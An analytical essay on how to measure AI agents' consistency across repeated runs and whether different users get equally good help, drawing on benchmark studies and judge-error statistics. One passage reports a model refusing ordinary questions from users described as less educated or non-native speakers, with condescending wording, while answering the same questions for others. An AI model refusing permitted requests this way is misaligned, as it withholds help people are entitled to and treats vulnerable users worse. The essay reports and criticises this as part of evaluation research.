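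On GAIA, outcome consistency barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, from 0.58 to 0.60, while accuracy rose from 33.2% to 62.8%. The tracker's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists these results, and GPT-5.2's row can be identified from its averages. After a correct answer, the chance of a second correct answer to the same question (pass^2 divided by pass@1) rose from about 60% to between 76% and 80%. Outcome consistency doesn't reflect this gain because it counts repeated failure the same as repeated success, and GPT-5.2 had more repeated failures.

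Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency is about 0.43. Without Claude 3 Haiku, which is consistent mainly because it fails, the correlation rises to 0.66. That is fairly strong, but the uncertainty is wide with only 14 agents from three companies.

### Are smaller models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, while calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with size. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways.

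The Gemini models fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line, had mixed results across three runs on eight airline tasks, compared with ten for 2.5 Pro. But Flash was less accurate and probably passed fewer tasks in all three runs, so a buyer wouldn't prefer it for having fewer mixed results. Gemini 3.5 Flash had higher outcome consistency than 3.1 Pro and almost the same accuracy, but it is also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

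The test settings may also have favored some of the older, smaller models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ran at their default settings, while Claude 3 Haiku could run at temperature zero, without random sampling. This difference may explain some of the variation in newer models. A fair test would run every model at the settings its developer recommends.

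Having several solution paths also doesn't by itself explain inconsistent outcomes. A model that can solve a problem in three good ways will vary its steps but still succeed every time. Its outcomes vary only if some of the paths it tries are worse than others, and taking a worse path arguably shows a lack of skill.

*Key Findings*, a summary on the tracker's website, takes the same results as a sign that developers are not yet training for consistency, since calibration and safety have improved noticeably in recent models while consistency has improved little. That is possible, but as the paper points out, companies keep their training methods private, and consistency may be harder to improve.

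GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' consistency usually rose or fell steadily across them. This is surprising because agents that nearly always pass the easy questions and nearly always fail the hard ones should be least consistent on the middle level. But the result doesn't count strongly against the incapacity view. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 55% over the three levels, it never gets low enough for the agent to fail consistently, so its consistency should fall throughout.

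### When the request arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured a model's best performance separately from how much its results vary. They took about 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and mathematics, and split each one into small pieces. In one condition, the model received the complete instruction at once. In another, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each condition.

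The researchers call a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten attempts its *aptitude*, and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles its *unreliability*. When the instruction arrived in pieces, average performance fell by 39%. Aptitude fell by about 15%, but unreliability more than doubled. On average, a model's best and worst attempts at the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

When the models received all the pieces in one message, they did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main cause. The problem came from the conversation itself. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then kept that answer when new information contradicted it.

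Random sampling wasn't the main cause either. Setting the temperature to zero made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini much less unreliable when the instruction was complete. When the instruction came in pieces, a gap of about 30 points remained even with both the model and the simulated user at zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, much as it did in the software repairs that Bjarnason and colleagues studied.

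The models kept most of their aptitude and lost their reliability, which seems to favor the view that consistency is separate, though the split between the two depends partly on how they are measured. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in eight attempts out of ten and one that succeeds in five both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model's successes drop from ten to seven, the whole loss counts as unreliability. The finding is still informative, because a model that could no longer do some tasks at all would have lost aptitude instead.

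Models with higher aptitude tended to be more reliable when given complete instructions, but even the best models were very unreliable when the instructions came in pieces. Consistency in one setting therefore didn't carry over to another, so a company should test its agent in conversations like those its customers have. Someone who favors waiting could also reply that working from incomplete information is itself a skill, which these models lacked. The models all date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different for current ones.

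### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the errors of more capable models come from steadily doing the wrong thing or from doing something different each time. Its authors, some of them at Anthropic, use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging many runs, and variance is how much the runs differ from one another. The paper defines *incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance.

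The researchers tested models on science questions, software repairs and other tasks. The longer a model reasoned, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This pattern also held when they compared runs of the same question, so it wasn't only because hard questions take longer. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on the hardest ones they were no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less.

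Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as models become more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its error is 0.40, and its incoherence is 25%. If a larger model has a squared bias and a variance of 0.05 each, its incoherence is 50%, even though its variance is half that of the small model.

On pass-or-fail tasks the effect is even stronger. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so incoherence, which is variance's share of that sum, equals p. If agent B improved from 70% to 90% on every task, its incoherence would also rise from 70% to 90%, even though the chance that two of its runs end differently would fall from 42% to 18%. Incoherence can help a safety researcher find out what kind of error remains, but it doesn't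 measure how often a company's agent will change its answer.

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). He argued that coherence increased with size in most of the experiments, and that the abstract gave too much weight to the exceptions. On some hard tasks, scale reduced bias faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining errors were inconsistent ones. Someone who read only the abstract might wrongly conclude that larger models generally become less consistent. A developer could reduce the inconsistent errors by running the model several times and combining the answers, which the researchers found also reduced incoherence. That is harder for an agent that takes actions, because it can't repeat an action such as sending a refund and then average the results.

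### What time horizons can show

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures capability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time those people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

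Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Each additional h minutes halves the chance of success, just as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life. Setting P(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1.25), or 0.32h. For 99% success, t is only about 0.014h.

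If the model is right, agents will become more dependable at any given task as their horizons grow, and the 80% horizon will remain a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. A developer could then predict the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon instead of measuring it. The prediction fits some agents better than others.

| Agent | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
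| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 min | 52 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

These are METR's figures from its original set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a slightly shorter 80% horizon. METR's estimate of Opus's 50% horizon was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours, but even at 109 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes.

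A time horizon combines differences between tasks with differences between runs, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model gained capability without gaining consistency. With an 80% success rate on 27-minute tasks, Opus could resemble agent A and always fail the same fifth of them, or resemble agent B and complete each one 80% of the time. Its pass^8 on those tasks would be 80% in the first case and 17% in the second.

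Steady failures alone could explain the missed prediction. Suppose Opus can never do 16% of the tasks at any length, perhaps because they need a skill it lacks, and that Ord's model holds for the rest with a half-life of 386 minutes. Then P(t) = 0.84 × 2^(−t/386), which is 50% at 289 minutes and 80% at 27 minutes, as METR measured. The same two figures would also fit if Opus were most likely to fail early in a task, while working out what to do, and less likely to fail as it went on. In that case, some of its failures on short tasks would vary from run to run. The horizons can't distinguish these explanations, but repeated runs of each task could.

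METR has since revised its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, although a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are now too easy for the newest models, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. For these models, the useful results are now on the shorter tasks, where METR could report the share of tasks an agent passes on every attempt.

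### An experiment that could separate the two views

The tracker's results so far suggest that more capable agents generally repeat their successes more often, and an agent close to perfect accuracy has to be consistent. But equal or higher accuracy doesn't guarantee equal consistency, as GPT-5.5's results on GAIA show, and a change in how users give their instructions can greatly reduce consistency. Even models that answered at least 96% of the very easy prompts in Humanity's First Exam didn't answer every variant correctly every time. A company that needs consistency should therefore measure it in each new model.

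No one yet knows whether developers also need to train agents for consistency, because these studies compare finished models that differ in many ways. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. One copy would get a reward for each successful run, as in ordinary training. The other would attempt each task eight times and get a reward only if all eight runs succeeded.

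The two rewards favor different improvements. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the first copy's expected reward is p and the second copy's is p⁸. A small increase in p raises the first copy's expected reward by the same amount on every task. It raises the second copy's by 8p⁷ times that amount, which is about 3.8 times for a task it completes 90% of the time and 0.06 times for one it completes half the time. Training therefore rewards the second copy strongly for perfecting tasks it already completes most of the time, and very little for learning hard ones. The second copy might end up with lower overall accuracy, which would be a drawback of training for consistency.

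To control for that drawback, the researchers would compare versions of the two copies with the same pass@1 on new tasks, running each task at least 20 times. If pass^8 were the same for both, consistency would depend only on accuracy, and waiting for better models would be enough. If the second copy had a higher pass^8, ordinary training would be producing less consistency than is possible at that accuracy. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the difference shrinks as capability grows.

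## Do different users get equally good help?

Running a task many times with one fixed prompt shows how consistently an agent handles that prompt, but not how it handles a customer who words the request differently, writes in another language or reveals who she is. Suppose an agent always processes the return when Mei writes "Please return my water bottle", but never does when another customer writes "I was hoping the bottle could go back." Eight runs with Mei's message give a pass^8 of 100%, and a hundred more would not reveal the other customer's failed returns.

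A matched test can reveal whether an agent helps different users equally well. The researcher writes two versions of a request with the same need and the same correct outcome, changing one thing about the user, then runs the agent on both and compares the quality of the outcomes. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023), a survey, calls the corresponding standard *counterfactual fairness*, under which a system is fair if its response would stay fair when a sensitive attribute, such as the user's gender, is hypothetically switched.

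When customers ask an agent for refunds, the researcher should check whether the right amount reached the right card and how much effort each customer had to make. Comparing the text of the replies would be misleading. A customer who writes in Tamil should get a reply in Tamil, which will share hardly a word with the English one, and two nearly identical replies may both promise a refund when the agent has filed only one.

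### One hundred matched requests

Suppose a shop writes each of 100 requests in two versions, one as a fluent English writer would phrase it and one as a learner would, and runs its agent once on each version.

| | Learner succeeds | Learner fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writer succeeds | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Fluent writer fails | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The average success rate is 72.5%. It would be the same if both groups succeeded 72.5% of the time, so readers can't tell from the average whether one group gets worse help. The worst-served group succeeds 65% of the time, which is what a learner can expect from this shop. The paired difference is 15 points (80 − 65, or 20 − 5), which is how much the learner's success rate drops because of the way she writes.

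Yet 25 requests ended differently, because five differed in the opposite direction. If 25 requests had succeeded only for the fluent writer and 25 only for the learner, the paired difference would have been zero, although half the requests had ended differently. Some researchers report such changes separately. *The Personalization Trap* (2025), for example, compares 15 models with and without a user's profile and reports a flip rate as well as accuracy.

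Some of the 25 requests might have had two different outcomes even if the same person had asked both times. The shop can estimate how many by rerunning each version unchanged. If the agent treats both groups alike, each should get the better result about equally often. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the 25 requests that ended differently and calculates how often 25 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5. That happens about 0.4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A split of 14 to 11 would have the same flip rate, but coin tosses would be at least that uneven about 69% of the time.

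### ReliabilityBench

Rabanser and colleagues tested one such change when they reworded requests in a hurried style. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined rewording with repeated runs and faulty tools in a single "reliability surface":

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with rewording at level ε and faults at level λ

When ε and λ are both zero, this is ordinary pass^k. At ε = 0.1, the software swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the details. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrases the request, adds irrelevant information and makes the user correct herself partway through. Success depends only on the final state. If the task is to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, the software checks that he has a confirmed seat on that flight, however the request was worded.

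Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% when requests were reworded at ε = 0.2, where GPT-4o's rate was 88.8%. On reworded requests, an agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools did slightly better than one that also reflected on its failures (90.0% against 86.3%), but the difference was three runs out of 80.

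The surface is much less certain than the drop from rewording. Gupta describes a fall from 96.9% with neither rewording nor faults to 84.0% with both, but the 96.9% is 155 of 160 runs, half of which had faults. Each corner of the surface has at most 80 runs per model, and no whole number of successes among them gives either percentage. The paper also claims that pass@1 overestimates reliability by 20% to 40%, but the largest gap in its results by task type is between a pass@1 of 87.5% and a pass^2 of 75%, an overestimate of about 17%.

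ReliabilityBench used only two runs per setting, two older models and 20 tasks, so its design is more useful than its measurements. Its changes in wording also don't correspond to particular groups of people, so it can show that wording matters but not who gets worse help.

### What two studies found in 2024

Two studies of chatbots looked directly at who the user was, and came to different conclusions.

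*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) studied fairness toward the person using a chatbot, rather than toward someone it judges, such as a job applicant. The researchers took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. A judge model rated the responses for accuracy, clarity and other qualities. Across six models, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in quality by gender or race.

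Eloundou and colleagues also looked for harmful stereotypes and corrected for chance much as the McNemar test does. Suppose two users named Mary and John ask for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time for both users, then in 25% of pairs Mary will get education and John engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, Mary will get engineering and John education. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this example. For random English prompts the net rate was below 0.1%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story.

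But a first name is a weak signal, and ChatGPT had access to one in only about 15% of chats. The study kept the wording of each message fixed, so it couldn't detect worse help for people who write differently. It also didn't follow conversations past the first reply.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B a much stronger signal by putting a short biography of the user before each of about 1,800 multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The drop was largest for non-native speakers with little education.

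Claude Opus also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. One refusal told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It sometimes refused to answer questions that it answered correctly for other users.

The two results are compatible, since a model's answers may depend on a user's life story even if they don't depend on the user's name. But few people describe themselves before asking a science question, and language models wrote most of the biographies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies exaggerated the traits, which may have exaggerated the results.

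Newer evidence suggests that stating a background reduces answer quality less than older studies found, though the measures differ. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found accuracy differences of up to 3.8% between stated identities with Llama 3.3-70B. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often answers left out information the user needed for a decision. It added one line to the model's memory, saying the user spoke English as a second language, left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The researchers had predicted increases in omissions of at least 10 percentage points for two of the four models, but the largest increase was 8, for Gemini with a second-language speaker. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero.

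Tests of how models judge other people also give mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank people instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

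### Wording can matter more than a stated identity

A user's dialect or style can also reveal her background, even if she doesn't state it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) treats stated and implied identity as separate signals, and implied identity may matter more for agents.

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) ran a matched test on email and office assistants. A language model rewrote each request in several styles, including formal, wordy and indirect ones. An indirect request hints at what the user wants without stating it. Software then checked that each rewrite kept the names and numbers, and a judge model checked that it expressed the same need. Two of the authors reviewed 120 rewrites and agreed with each other on the intent of every one.

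Indirect wording was the only style change that significantly hurt the main model, gpt-5.6-terra, on all three benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on questions about an email archive and by 10.7 points on WorkBench, a set of office tasks. Success fell by 22.4 points on ToolTalk, which tests tool use in conversations.

The failures were mostly omissions. When users wrote formally, the share of WorkBench tasks in which the agent used no tool rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, and its accuracy fell by about as much. The agent also made fewer unwanted changes, so a test that counted only harmful actions would have shown an improvement.

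The results on ToolTalk also show why a company needs more than one measure of fairness.

| Model | Original wording | Indirect wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 52.7% | about 30% | 22.4 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 39.3% | about 25% | 14.3 points |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 37.3% | about 18% | 19.7 points |

Chen and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring model was not the fairest, and terra has the largest gap. But people who ask indirectly would still get the best help from terra. A company that chose Kimi for its smaller gap would give both groups worse help.

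The study made 42 comparisons for terra without correcting for their number, so about two could have reached significance by chance. The largest effects of indirect and formal wording are too strong to be due to chance, but the dialect results are less certain. Simulated Singapore English significantly lowered terra's scores on all three benchmarks, by 2.6 to 8.7 points. The other varieties had less consistent effects. Simulated Indian English lowered terra's score by 14.7 points on ToolTalk but only 1.9 on WorkBench, and simulated Black South African English made no difference on ToolTalk. Rule-based software produced these versions with as many dialect features as it could, so they are an extreme case and don't reflect how most speakers write.

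### Real speakers and other languages

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared how well an agent helped real people who spoke different dialects. Participants played the customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between young participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not significant.

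The two American groups differed in both race and dialect, so the study can't fully separate the two. But the agent saw only what people typed, so the gap must have come through their messages, including how fully they passed on the instructions they had been given. In a sample of 45 failed conversations from the study, the researchers attributed 62.2% of the failures to the user and 24.5% to the agent.

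Real customers also leave things out, and a helpful agent asks about a missing detail before it acts, so such omissions don't show that the agent is fair and the customers are careless. Agents called the right tool with wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of those with the other group. A company can reduce such errors, whoever was at fault, by having the agent confirm the details first.

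Differences between languages are harder to measure, because translation can break the test. Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BabelArena*, translated 699 agent tasks into 23 languages. When they translated the parts of 40 tasks independently into Chinese, 20% of the tasks had broken references, such as a product with one name in the request and another in the database. An agent would fail those tasks however well it understood Chinese. Coordinating the translations and checking them repeatedly reduced this to 2.5%. *J-tau* gives examples of a similar fault in another translated benchmark, where customers spoke Japanese but the tools accepted values only in a different language.

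With the improved translations, all five frontier models tested still had lower average success in languages with little training data, such as Lao and Tamil, than in languages such as English and Spanish. On one set of tasks, agents working in the languages with little data also processed 1.69 to 2.06 times as much input text, measured in tokens, as they did in English, over about the same number of turns. Anyone who pays by the token would therefore pay more for help that fails more often. Translation quality may still explain part of the gap in success. On a five-point scale, it averaged 4.28 for the languages with the most data and 3.91 for those with the least, which were rated by a language model.

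### The same request on ten different phones

Users who send identical messages can also get unequal help, because an agent may work in an app filled with each person's own content. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, took ten user profiles from PersonaLens, an existing benchmark for conversational assistants, and filled ten phone apps with posts, songs and chats to match each profile. They then gave six agents, all based on small open models, the same 120 types of task for every user.

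Average success was 50.0%, ranging from 43.8% for the worst-served user to 53.1% for the best-served. But only 16.7% to 25.8% of tasks, depending on the agent, succeeded for all ten users. A typical failure was opening a post with a similar title before scrolling far enough to find the right one. The share of tasks that succeed for all users is pass^k with different users in place of repeated runs, so it also falls when an agent is inconsistent from run to run. Running each task ten times for a single user would show how much of the drop comes from this inconsistency.

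Training on examples raised one agent's average success from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks that succeeded for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. That drop is only three tasks and could be chance, but the higher average hadn't made the agent more dependable across users. Park and colleagues then trained it to reduce the differences between users. They ran each task twice for each of two users and rewarded runs that completed steps the others had missed. Average success rose to 64.5%, and the share of tasks that succeeded for all ten users, none of whom had appeared in the training, rose to 27.5%.

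### Same treatment or equally good results?

People who agree that an agent should be fair can still disagree about what fairness requires. Some want it to handle the same request the same way for every user, while others want every user to get equally good results, even if the agent has to treat them differently.

One reason to treat users the same is that an agent usually knows little about them. Eloundou and colleagues note that a name doesn't reliably indicate a person's demographic group, and that the group is a poor guide to what one person needs. A chatbot that recommends Asian restaurants to everyone with an Asian-sounding name will please some users and stereotype others. Users also can't see what they are missing. The villager whom Claude refused had no way to know that others got the answer, and the refusal sounded considerate. A rule that the user's identity must not change the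 answer is easy to test and doesn't allow considerate-sounding excuses for treating some users differently.

Even preferences that users state themselves can make an agent's answers worse in ways they may not notice. In *Remembered as Brief*, a stored preference for short answers raised the share of Gemini's answers that lacked decision-critical information from 16% to 64%. Someone who once asked for short answers probably didn't want the agent to omit a warning about a deadline. An agent that learns preferences in the way described earlier could therefore satisfy a user while giving her worse information than a new user would get.

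The same response can be far more useful to one person than to another. A page of legal English that helps a lawyer may be useless to someone who has just started learning the language. An agent that ignores this difference serves only one of them. Users also add their own conditions, which an agent has to respect to be helpful.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents that operate a web browser. In one example, a simulated older user wanted to hire someone on a freelancing site, but asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent prepared the offer and stopped. The user rated this 5 out of 5, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because the original task was to send the offer.

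The full test used 74 tasks and nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Simulated users with 44 profiles made the requests in their own words and answered the agent's questions.

| Who asks | Average task completion | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, no profile | 68.9% | 4.04 |
| Experts | 50.4% | 3.59 |
| Busy practical users | 44.5% | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 41.4% | 3.42 |
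| Older adults | 40.2% | 3.10 |

This is a looser comparison than a matched test, because the users could leave out requirements or add new ones. The groups also differed in age, education, income, seniority and time pressure, so the results don't show which of these mattered. The older adults, for example, had less education and lower incomes than the experts.

Legitimate differences in what people wanted explain only a small part of the loss. Of the cases that lost points, 11.2% were stops that the user requested. In 59.9%, the agent worked on something the user asked for and got it wrong. Li and colleagues tried showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile and requiring it to ask a question first, but neither was enough to recover the lost task completion. Across the models, only 24% of the agents' questions were about a requirement the user had left out, so better questions might help more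 than longer profiles.

Measuring whether different users get equally good help also requires counting the people who stop asking for it. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) studied blind people who used agents to operate desktop programs. After an agent failed at advanced formatting in Word, some participants avoided similar editing tasks in OneNote. Success rates covered only the tasks participants chose to attempt, so the rates could rise as people gave up on the hard ones. A company that compared only its usage records could therefore miss some of its worst service, whereas a matched test gives every group the same tasks.

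*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* proposes a system that removes personal details irrelevant to the question, writes a neutral answer, and then optionally adapts the style to the user without changing the content. This works well for facts such as the boiling point of water, which are the same for everyone. Advice is harder because the system has to recognize which personal details, such as a nut allergy, should change the content.

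A sensible default is for the agent to adapt to what users say they need, and not to guess their needs from a name or dialect. A user who asks for simple language should get it, along with every fact that affects her decision. A company can check this by comparing the facts in the simple and standard answers, then asking people from each group whether they could act on the answer they received.

Some decisions should not be personalised. If a written policy allows refunds within 30 days, the agent should approve a valid request on day 29 and refuse one on day 31, whatever the customer's name, dialect or manners. Refund amounts, fees and identity checks should not depend on these traits either. If the policy itself distinguishes between customers, as when an airline gives members more free bags, a matched test should compare two people with the same membership. The agent may explain its decision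 in Tamil or in simpler English, as long as all customers learn about the same options.

Equal averages are not enough for such decisions. If the 100 invented requests were all refund claims under a written policy, one of the two decisions would be wrong in each of the 25 that ended differently. The five that went in the learner's favor would not make up for any of the 20 that went against her.

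## How far the scores can be trusted

The comparisons in the earlier sections rely on measured scores, but measuring the same agent again would rarely give exactly the same score. Five things can differ between the two measurements.

| Source of variation | What differs | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which problems the test happens to contain | Add tasks |
| Runs | What the agent does on the same task | Rerun each task |
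| Users | Who asks, and how | Change the simulated user or bring in people |
| Judges | The grade for the same finished run | Grade saved runs again |
| Dates | The model version, server load or tools | Repeat the test on other days |

Most published scores mix variation from the agent, the judge and the simulated user. An agent may therefore look inconsistent because its judge is inconsistent, or look better than a rival because its simulated user was more cooperative.

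### Tasks and runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible tasks. An agent finds some tasks easier than others, and its result on any one task also varies from run to run. If p is its chance of success on a task, the variance of a single result is the sum of these two parts:

total variance = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) within tasks

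ShellBench's three rates for GPT-6 Astra (pass@1 of 62.5%, pass@3 of 75.1% and pass^3 of 48.8%) are enough to calculate both the total variance in its results and the part that comes from differences between tasks. For pass-or-fail results, the total variance depends only on pass@1. It is the pass rate times the failure rate, or 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234.

The within-task part, p(1 − p), is the chance that one run of a task succeeds and a second run fails. Only the 26.3% of cases with mixed results contribute to it. A mixed case has six ordered pairs of different runs, and in two of them the first run succeeds and the second fails, so the chance is 1/3. The average over all cases is 0.263/3, or about 0.088, which leaves about 0.147 for differences between tasks.

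The intraclass correlation is the between-task share of the total variance, here 0.147/0.234 = 0.63. It is also the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. It would be 1 for agent A, which always solved the same seven tasks out of ten, and 0 for agent B, which had the same chance of success on every task.

The intraclass correlation depends on both the agent and the test. If ShellBench added 100 impossible tasks, Astra's score would rise from 0.63 to 0.80 even though the agent had not changed. The figure is therefore not comparable across benchmarks.

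With n tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of pass@1, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√[(0.147 + 0.088/K)/n]

| Runs per task | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Unlimited | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |

Repeating each task more times shows how consistent the agent is, but only adding tasks makes the average much more precise. Running 100 tasks three times each gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 71% for the average. Running 300 different tasks once each would cut the standard error to 2.8 points with the same number of runs, but would not show how consistent the agent is.

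This calculation does not separate out the five harnesses and three effort levels in Astra's cases, so part of the 0.147 reflects differences among them. The standard errors apply to an agent tested in one setting with the same variance split, not to Astra's pooled average. They also assume that the tasks resemble a random sample of the agent's future work, which is rarely quite true.

A company that cares only about these 100 tasks can ignore the between-task variation. Its standard error would be 3.0 points with one run per task and 1.7 with three. Koc and colleagues describe run-to-run variation in ShellBench as small, with a median standard deviation of 2.0 points between attempts. That figure comes from repeating the same tasks, and a new set of 100 would probably change the scores more.

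### Comparing two agents

The same tasks tend to be hard for different agents, so comparing two agents task by task is more precise than comparing their averages. Suppose two agents each have a standard error of 4.2 points on 100 tasks, and their results correlate at 0.5, the value Miller uses in an example. The standard error of the difference between them is 4.2 points if their results are paired by task and 5.9 if they are not. Even with pairing, a lead of less than about 8 points could be chance.

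In ShellBench's safety results, the share of runs that failed a safety criterion was 11.1 percentage points higher for Gemini 4 Carbon than for Astra. Koc and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for that difference by resampling tasks, and it runs from 6.4 to 16.1 points. The interval is almost ten points wide, even though each model had 4,500 runs, because all those runs were on the same 100 tasks.

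A common mistake is to treat repeated runs of the same task as independent results. With Astra's variance split, that would give a standard error of 2.8 points for three runs of 100 tasks, instead of the correct 4.2. The same problem arises with groups of related questions, such as the four variants in each family of Humanity's First Exam. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

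Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two thirds of the variance then lies within questions, and repeated runs can average it out. If temperature zero makes the model pick its more likely answer every time, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance is unchanged, but all of it now lies between questions, where repetition can't reduce it.

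### When the judge is wrong

Suppose an agent does every task correctly on every run, but the judge model wrongly fails 5% of runs at random. The agent's pass@1 is 95%, but its pass^8 is 66% (0.95⁸) and its outcome consistency is 0.81, so a reader would think the agent was erratic. If the judge instead failed the same 5% of tasks every time, pass^8 would stay at 95%.

Wrong passes inflate pass@k in the same way. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of bad runs, an agent that can never do a task will have a pass@8 of 34%. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore partly reflects the judge's errors.

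Koc and colleagues compared ShellBench's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, with human graders. Annotators graded 290 decisions on single criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of these decisions, 278 had a reference label, either the majority view or a lone annotator's view.

| Judge's verdict | Annotators agreed | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 186 | 12 |
| Fail | 64 | 16 |

The judge agreed with the annotators on 89.9% of the decisions. Because most verdicts were passes, two graders with the same pass rates as the judge and the annotators would agree about 60% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

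The annotators disagreed with one in five of the judge's fail verdicts and 6% of its passes. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. The judge failed 15.7% of all ShellBench runs on safety. That figure may be too high, but 17 fail verdicts are too few to estimate by how much.

Agreement on single criteria doesn't measure how accurate whole-task grades are, as Koc and colleagues acknowledge. A single wrong verdict can change a task's grade. If 6% of pass verdicts were wrong, independently of one another, all eight verdicts in a run with eight passes would be correct about 61% of the time. Mistakes probably cluster on a few hard-to-judge criteria, so the true figure is likely higher, but nobody has measured it.

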